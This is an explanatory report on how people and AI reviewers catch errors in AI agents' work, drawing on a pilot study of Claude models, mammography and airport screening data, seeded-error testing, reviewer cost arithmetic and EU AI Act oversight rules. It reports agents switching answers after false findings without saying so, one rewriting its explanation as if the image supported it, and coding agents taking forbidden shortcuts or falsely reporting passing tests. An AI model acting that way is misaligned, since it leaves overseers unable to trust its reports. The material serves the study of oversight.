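| Claude Sonnet 5 | 15 of 20 | 3 of 15 (20%) | 13 of 15 (87%) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 13 of 18 | 1 of 13 (8%) | 10 of 13 (77%) |

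The most advanced model almost always resisted the tool's finding but usually gave in to the radiologist's. Ordinary inconsistency cannot explain this difference, because it would have affected the responses to both. But one finding arrived as structured data and the other as prose in the conversation, so Roy and colleagues cannot tell whether the source or the format made the difference. In the chest X-ray experiment, both kinds of advice looked alike and the source made no difference. The format could matter a lot for AI reviewers, since the summaries they receive from other agents are usually prose.

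A model can also resist a tool without using it well. Opus 5 gave the same answer in 16 of 18 cases whether the tool's finding was true or false, so it seems to have mostly ignored the tool. Sonnet 5 never called the tool on seven of its 15 questions, and it switched its answer on three of the other eight.

Haiku 4.5 was the most accurate model from the image alone and the most easily misled by the tool. This resembles the claim that CAD harms the best readers most, but with at most 20 questions per model, the differences in unaided accuracy could easily be due to chance. The study is a pilot, and Roy and colleagues had planned to use 251 questions.

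Agents changed their answers less often after a false finding from the tool when they were told to check automated findings against the image. The rate fell from 83% to 50% for Haiku 4.5 and from 20% to zero for Sonnet 5, but neither drop was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Even with the instruction, agents that changed their answers never mentioned that the tool's finding conflicted with their first answer.

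They rarely did so in the other conditions either. In one case, Opus 5 first described both halves of the diaphragm as normally curved, which was correct. After receiving the radiologist's false finding, it described the curve as lost and cited the image as evidence. A person who read only the second explanation could not tell that the agent had changed its answer.

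## Choosing, testing and combining reviewers

AI reviewers accept errors too, so organisations that use AI agents will probably still want people to check the most important work. These organisations must decide which reviewers to choose, how to test them and how to combine them. Breast screening and airport security provide good data on testing. The data on pairs of readers come from medicine, so advice on combining people who review agents rests more on arithmetic and judgement.

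### Why a job title is a weak guide

*Performance of radiologists and radiographers in double reading mammograms* (Chen, James and colleagues, 2023) compared 224 radiologists with 177 radiographers who read 1.4 million English screening mammograms in a year. The table shows their results as first readers.

| | Cancers found per 1,000 mammograms | Recall rate | Recalled women who had cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
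| Radiologists | 7.84 | 5.0% | 17.1% |
| Radiographers | 7.53 | 5.2% | 16.1% |
| More than 10 years' experience | 7.75 | 4.8% | 17.5% |
| Up to 5 years' experience | 7.71 | 5.8% | 14.9% |

Neither profession nor experience made a statistically significant difference to the number of cancers found. But the more experienced readers recalled fewer women, and a larger share of those women had cancer. This fits the experiments in which seniority mainly reduced false alarms.

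Unlike complete beginners, all of these readers had trained for the job. *How new readers perform as compared to more experienced readers* (Chen, 2016) reports that 59 new readers detected 72% of the cancers in a test set, compared with 86% for 726 experienced readers. An employer can therefore reasonably use experience to rule out novices. But people with the same job can differ by much more than these two groups did. According to Michalopoulou, 110 readers in six countries detected an average of 74% of the cancers in a similar test, with a standard deviation of 20 points and individual scores from 0% to 100%. Some of this spread is due to luck, and some may reflect differences between countries.

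These figures do not measure how people respond when a machine is wrong. Nothing on a CV predicts that reliably, and unaided skill may not either, so it seems safest to test each candidate on the kinds of error the machine makes. For a coding agent, these include forbidden shortcuts, false reports that tests passed, and plausible code that uses the wrong method. Candidates should also see the summary the agent would normally provide, since a confident explanation may make an error harder to reject. This recommendation is a judgement, as no study seems to have checked whether such a test predicts how well someone reviews real agents.

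### Testing with seeded errors

A seeded error is a known mistake placed among real work to test whether a reviewer catches it. To run the test, an employer first collects agent outputs that experts have checked thoroughly. Someone then adds a fault to some of them, changes the agent's summary to match, and puts them in the reviewer's queue. The system records the reviewer's decision and removes the faulty item before anyone can use it.

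The test also needs to include correct outputs, because a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every seeded error. Real errors that someone caught earlier are probably better test material than invented ones, which may be too easy to spot. Measuring acceptance as well as accuracy would require other reviewers to judge the same items without seeing the agent's conclusions.

*Human review*, from the UK data protection regulator (ICO), lists a similar option for people who review automated decisions. In "mystery shopping", an organisation deliberately gives reviewers misleading information to check that their input is meaningful.

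### Fictional threats in airport baggage

Airports have long used seeded errors in live work. Threat image projection adds an X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife to the image of a passenger's bag, typically for 1% to 4% of bags. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether the threat was fictional. If it was not fictional, staff inspect the bag. The European Union requires extra training for screeners who score below a threshold.

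In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed 1,199,838 threat image projections shown to 728 screeners at one European airport over four years. They measured reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between screeners rather than chance. About 100 projections per screener gave a reliability of 0.7 as long as the average detection rate stayed below 90%. Over the whole period, it took an average of 214 projections to reach 0.8 and 481 to reach 0.9. They recommend a reliability of at least 0.8 if the score has consequences for the screener.

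The Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of a test that is *k* times as long:

new reliability = *k* × old reliability / (1 + (*k* − 1) × old reliability)

If 100 projections give a reliability of 0.7, then 30 give (0.3 × 0.7) / (1 − 0.7 × 0.7), or 0.41. More than half of the variation in scores on such a short test would be due to luck. Reliability would be higher for a group of reviewers who differed more from each other than these screeners did.

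The scores also predicted how well screeners detected real objects. The airport ran 1,184 covert tests in which people tried to smuggle prohibited items past the X-ray, and screeners caught 79% of them. The odds of catching an item were nearly 1.5 times as high for each standard deviation increase in a screener's projection score, so screeners one standard deviation above average would catch about 85% of the items and those one standard deviation below about 72%.

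Copying this system directly would present three problems. Screeners detected more projections than real objects, so their scores overstated how well they detected real objects. The test also became less informative over the four years as average scores rose towards the maximum, perhaps because screeners improved or recognised the images. The number of projections needed for a reliability of 0.7 roughly doubled, from 93 to 189, so an employer would have to keep replacing its seeded errors. Finally, Buser and colleagues had no usable data on false alarms.

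Baggage screening also differs from reviewing an agent's work. The X-ray machines in this study did not detect explosives automatically, so the test measured how well screeners searched on their own, not whether they would reject a machine's wrong result.

### The PERFORMS test sets

British breast screening instead uses a separate test called PERFORMS (Personal Performance in Mammographic Screening). For more than 30 years, every reader in the national programme has had to take part. Readers now judge sets of 60 challenging cases at their usual workstations, get feedback on each case as soon as they finish the set, and later see how they compare with their colleagues.

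In *The relationship between missed breast cancers on mammography*, Chen, James and colleagues (2021) compared 536 readers' results on the PERFORMS test with their live screening results over three years. Readers who missed more cancers in the test also tended to miss more as first readers in practice, where the second reader caught them. They conclude that PERFORMS accurately reflects live performance, but the correlation was 0.23, which accounts for only about 5% of the variation between readers.

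The true relationship is probably stronger, because chance has a large effect on both measures. A first reader who judged 4,500 mammograms over the three years would see about 40 women with cancer. A reader who missed four of these cancers could easily have missed two or six by chance. PERFORMS looks useful for finding readers who may need help, but too imprecise for ranking everyone else.

Test sets can also serve as training. In 2021, the organisers offered an optional set designed to reduce false alarms. *Can a specificity-focused PERFORMS case set affect the performance of breast screening* (Chen, James and colleagues, 2023) found that the 317 readers who took the tests before and after this set had a significantly lower recall rate on the second test. However, the two tests contained different cases, so the set may not have caused all of the reduction.

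PERFORMS measures unaided reading, but the organisers could fairly easily extend it to test how readers respond to machine errors. *The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening* describes a study in which AI read 600 PERFORMS cases. The organisers could show readers the cases that the AI misread, together with its output.

### Live seeding or a separate test

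People catch more errors when errors are common. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) tested this in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* by adding real mammograms, 50 with cancer and 50 without, to a hospital screening service's normal work over nine months. Later, six radiologists read all 100 in a single session. According to *Even Expert Mammographers Can Miss Breast Cancer Cases*, readers missed 30% of the cancers during normal screening and 12% in the single session.

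A laboratory experiment with baggage images gave a similar result. Wolfe says in *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers* (Scientific American) that volunteers missed about 20% of guns and knives when half the bags contained one, and about 40% when only 2% did.

A separate test with many errors therefore tends to overestimate how much a reviewer catches in ordinary work. Live seeding avoids most of this problem and may improve performance, because it makes errors less rare and gives reviewers feedback. But it is slow. If 3% of outputs contain a seeded error and each review takes six minutes, a reviewer needs about 1,700 outputs, or more than four weeks of full-time work, to meet 50 seeded errors. A sensible compromise would be to select reviewers with a separate test and then monitor them with live seeding.

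### How many errors a test needs

The margin of error for a reviewer's catch rate *p* after *n* seeded errors is roughly

margin = 1.96 × √(*p* × (1 − *p*) / *n*)

A reviewer who catches 15 of 30 errors has a measured catch rate of 50%, with a margin of about 18 points, so their true rate could be from 32% to 68%. With 100 errors, the margin is still about 10 points.

Comparing two people takes more errors than many employers would expect. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between catch rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, each person needs about

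*n* = 7.84 × (*p*₁ × (1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂ × (1 − *p*₂)) / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Distinguishing a reviewer who catches 20% of errors from one who catches 45% requires 7.84 × (0.16 + 0.2475) / 0.0625, or about 50 errors per reviewer. Distinguishing 35% from 45% would require about 370 per reviewer.

An employer should not measure reviewers' performance on the same errors it used to select them, for the same reason that researchers use split sampling. The people who scored best will probably do somewhat worse on new errors because luck helped them the first time, and the employer could mistake this decline for fatigue or too much trust in the agent.

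### One senior or two juniors

Suppose agents produce 10,000 outputs, 4% of which are flawed, and juniors catch 20% of the flawed ones while seniors catch 45%. These numbers are illustrative. The catch rates roughly match how often inexperienced and very experienced radiologists in the Cologne experiment were right when the suggestion was wrong, but nobody has shown that they apply to software. "Senior" here means someone who has achieved the higher rate on a good test.

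One senior catches 180 of the 400 flawed outputs, and one junior catches 80. If two people review every output and either can reject it, the share they catch depends on their miss rates, *m*₁ and *m*₂, and on the correlation between their misses, *ρ*:

share caught = 1 − *m*₁*m*₂ − *ρ* × √(*m*₁(1 − *m*₁) × *m*₂(1 − *m*₂))

Two juniors each have a miss rate of 0.8. If their misses are independent, together they catch 1 − 0.64 = 36%, or 144 outputs. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, they catch 1 − 0.64 − 0.08 = 28%, or 112.

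| Reviewers | Caught if misses are independent | Caught if misses correlate at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Two juniors | 144 | 112 |
| One senior and one junior | 224 | 184 |
| Two seniors | 279 | 230 |

When misses are correlated, adding a junior to a senior catches only four more flawed outputs, because the junior finds almost nothing that the senior misses. Adding more juniors does not help much either. Three juniors together catch more than one senior does if their misses are independent, but it takes nine if every pair has a correlation of 0.5, at least in a standard model (the beta-binomial) in which some errors are much harder than others for everyone.

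A correlation near 0.5 between two reviewers' misses seems realistic. In the UK trial of the ImageChecker, the misses of unaided readers and of the software had a correlation of about 0.43. According to ecancer's *AI performs comparably to human readers of mammograms*, a second reader increases cancer detection by 6% to 15%. If one reader finds 80% of cancers, an equally good and independent second reader would increase detection by 20%. The smaller reported gains correspond to correlations between 0.25 and 0.7, although arbitration may also have discarded some of the second reader's correct recalls.

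Reviewers who read the same persuasive summary from an agent could be even more likely to miss the same errors. An employer might reduce the correlation between their misses by hiding the first reviewer's decision from the second, or by giving one of them the record of the agent's actions without its summary. Both ideas are plausible but untested with agents.

### Pay, reading time and false alarms

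The choice of reviewers depends on the cost of their time and false alarms as well as the number of errors they catch. Suppose each review takes six minutes, and juniors earn $40 an hour and seniors $100. Suppose also that juniors wrongly reject 6% of sound outputs and seniors 5%, similar to the English recall rates by experience, and that each false alarm costs $50 to resolve. The table uses the same correlation for false alarms as for misses.

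| Reviewers | Errors caught | False alarms | Pay | Total cost | Cost per error caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One junior | 80 | 576 | $40,000 | $68,800 | $860 |
| Two juniors, independent | 144 | 1,117 | $80,000 | $135,850 | $943 |
| Two juniors, correlated | 112 | 847 | $80,000 | $122,350 | $1,092 |
| One senior | 180 | 480 | $100,000 | $124,000 | $689 |

The senior is the best value here despite earning two and a half times as much as a junior, but this depends on the assumptions. If the senior caught more errors partly by being more willing to reject outputs, and so rejected 15% of sound ones instead of 5%, the cost per error caught would rise to $956, more than for one junior.

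Reading time matters as much as pay. If the senior took 12 minutes per output, pay would double to $200,000 and each error caught would cost $1,244. Whether this is still worthwhile depends on the cost of a missed error:

net saving = errors caught × cost of a miss − pay − false alarms × cost of each

| Reviewers | Net saving if a miss costs $1,200 | Net saving if a miss costs $5,000 |
|---|---|---|
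| One junior | $27,200 | $331,200 |
| Two juniors, independent | $36,950 | $584,150 |
| Two juniors, correlated | $12,050 | $437,650 |
| One slow senior | −$8,000 | $676,000 |

If misses do little harm, two juniors are the best choice when their misses are independent, and one junior is best when they are correlated. If misses do serious harm, the slow senior is clearly best. An employer should therefore replace these rates with its own test results before deciding, especially since seniority may help less with faults that the agent fails to report.

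### Dividing the work

Most organisations have too few strong reviewers to check everything, so those reviewers should check the work where a miss would do the most harm. Suppose the seniors have time for 2,000 of the 10,000 outputs, and 2,000 of the outputs are high-stakes, with 80 flawed ones among them. If the seniors read a random fifth of all the work and juniors read the rest, together they catch 20 of those 80. If the seniors read the high-stakes work instead, they catch 36. The total caught across all 10,000 outputs is 100 either way.

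For a small sample of outputs, a reviewer could also form a judgement before seeing the agent's conclusions. Evidence that this order protects readers is mixed, so the main reason to do it is measurement: it shows what people would have decided on their own. If two reviewers judge the same sample separately, the overlap between their findings gives an estimate of how many flaws there are:

estimated flaws = (found by first × found by second) / found by both

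Two independent seniors who read all 10,000 outputs would each find 180 flaws and have 81 in common, from which the formula gives the correct total of 400. But with a correlation of 0.5, they would have about 130 in common, and the formula would give about 250. They would conclude that they had missed only about 20 flaws when they had actually missed about 170. Seeded errors do not have this problem, because the employer knows how many there are.

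When two reviewers disagree, a third can arbitrate. This is done in breast screening, where the arbitrator need not be a doctor. PHE Screening's *New breast screening guidance enables radiographers to get involved in arbitration* (2016) describes how English radiographers took on this role.

With two juniors whose errors correlate at 0.5, about 605 outputs would go to arbitration, and only 64 of these would be flawed. A senior who reviewed them from scratch and caught 45% of the flawed ones would catch 29. Adding the 48 flawed outputs that both juniors rejected gives 77, fewer than one junior would catch alone. The arbitrator should therefore see the junior's exact objection, since confirming a specific fault is usually easier than finding it. If this allowed the senior to uphold 90% of the valid objections, the total caught would be about 106, and false alarms would still fall from 847 to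 about 330.

Reviewers should probably also do some work without the agent, to keep their skills and to provide an up-to-date unaided baseline, though the evidence for this is weak. Michalopoulou, Pugalenthi and colleagues (2023), in *A comparison of breast screening performance based on a standardised test*, looked at PERFORMS results from 2020, when English screening stopped for about three months because of COVID-19. Readers detected 94.9% of cancers that year and correctly passed 78.9% of the breasts that did not need recall, compared with averages of 89.6% and 82.7% over eight years of tests. They seem to have become more willing to recall, rather than worse at telling cancer from healthy tissue. But each year's test used different cases, and specificity had been just as low in 2019. The results from colonoscopy also conflict, so regular unaided practice is a precaution that takes little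 effort but has not been proven to preserve skills.

*Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* reports that EU rules limit airport screeners to 20 minutes of continuous image inspection, but that little is known about how their performance changes over that time. An employer could use seeded errors to find out how long its own reviewers can work before they begin to miss more.

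### Oversight duties under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems that it classifies as high-risk, including many used in hiring, education, law enforcement and medical devices. An agent that only writes ordinary business software would usually fall outside these categories.

The Act divides the duties between providers, who develop the systems, and deployers, who use them. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must enable the people who oversee a system to understand its capacities and limitations, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also enable these people to "remain aware of the possible tendency" to rely too much on the output, which the Act calls automation bias. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

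These duties do not apply yet. The EU postponed them in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, partly because the technical standards were late. According to the amended text in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 113*, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* gives a later date of 2 August 2030 for high-risk systems intended for public authorities.

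A broader duty on AI literacy already applies to providers and deployers of all AI systems, but the same regulation weakened it. They previously had to ensure that staff were sufficiently literate in AI. Under the new wording, in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), they must support the development of AI literacy but explicitly need not guarantee any individual's level.

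Making reviewers aware of automation bias is also a weak goal, since warnings did little to reduce missed findings in experiments. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias, and that the awareness requirement is hard to enforce. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that traditional compliance tests cannot easily handle human oversight requirements.

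Article 26 gives deployers a better reason to test reviewers, because it requires them to be competent. It sets no minimum catch rate and does not mention seeded errors, but results from a seeded-error test would be much stronger evidence of competence than a job title or a certificate from a course on automation bias.

Article 14 requires two reviewers only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition at a distance. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before the deployer acts on it, with possible exceptions for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. The second check may add very little if the second person can see the first one's decision or if both rely on the same misleading score.
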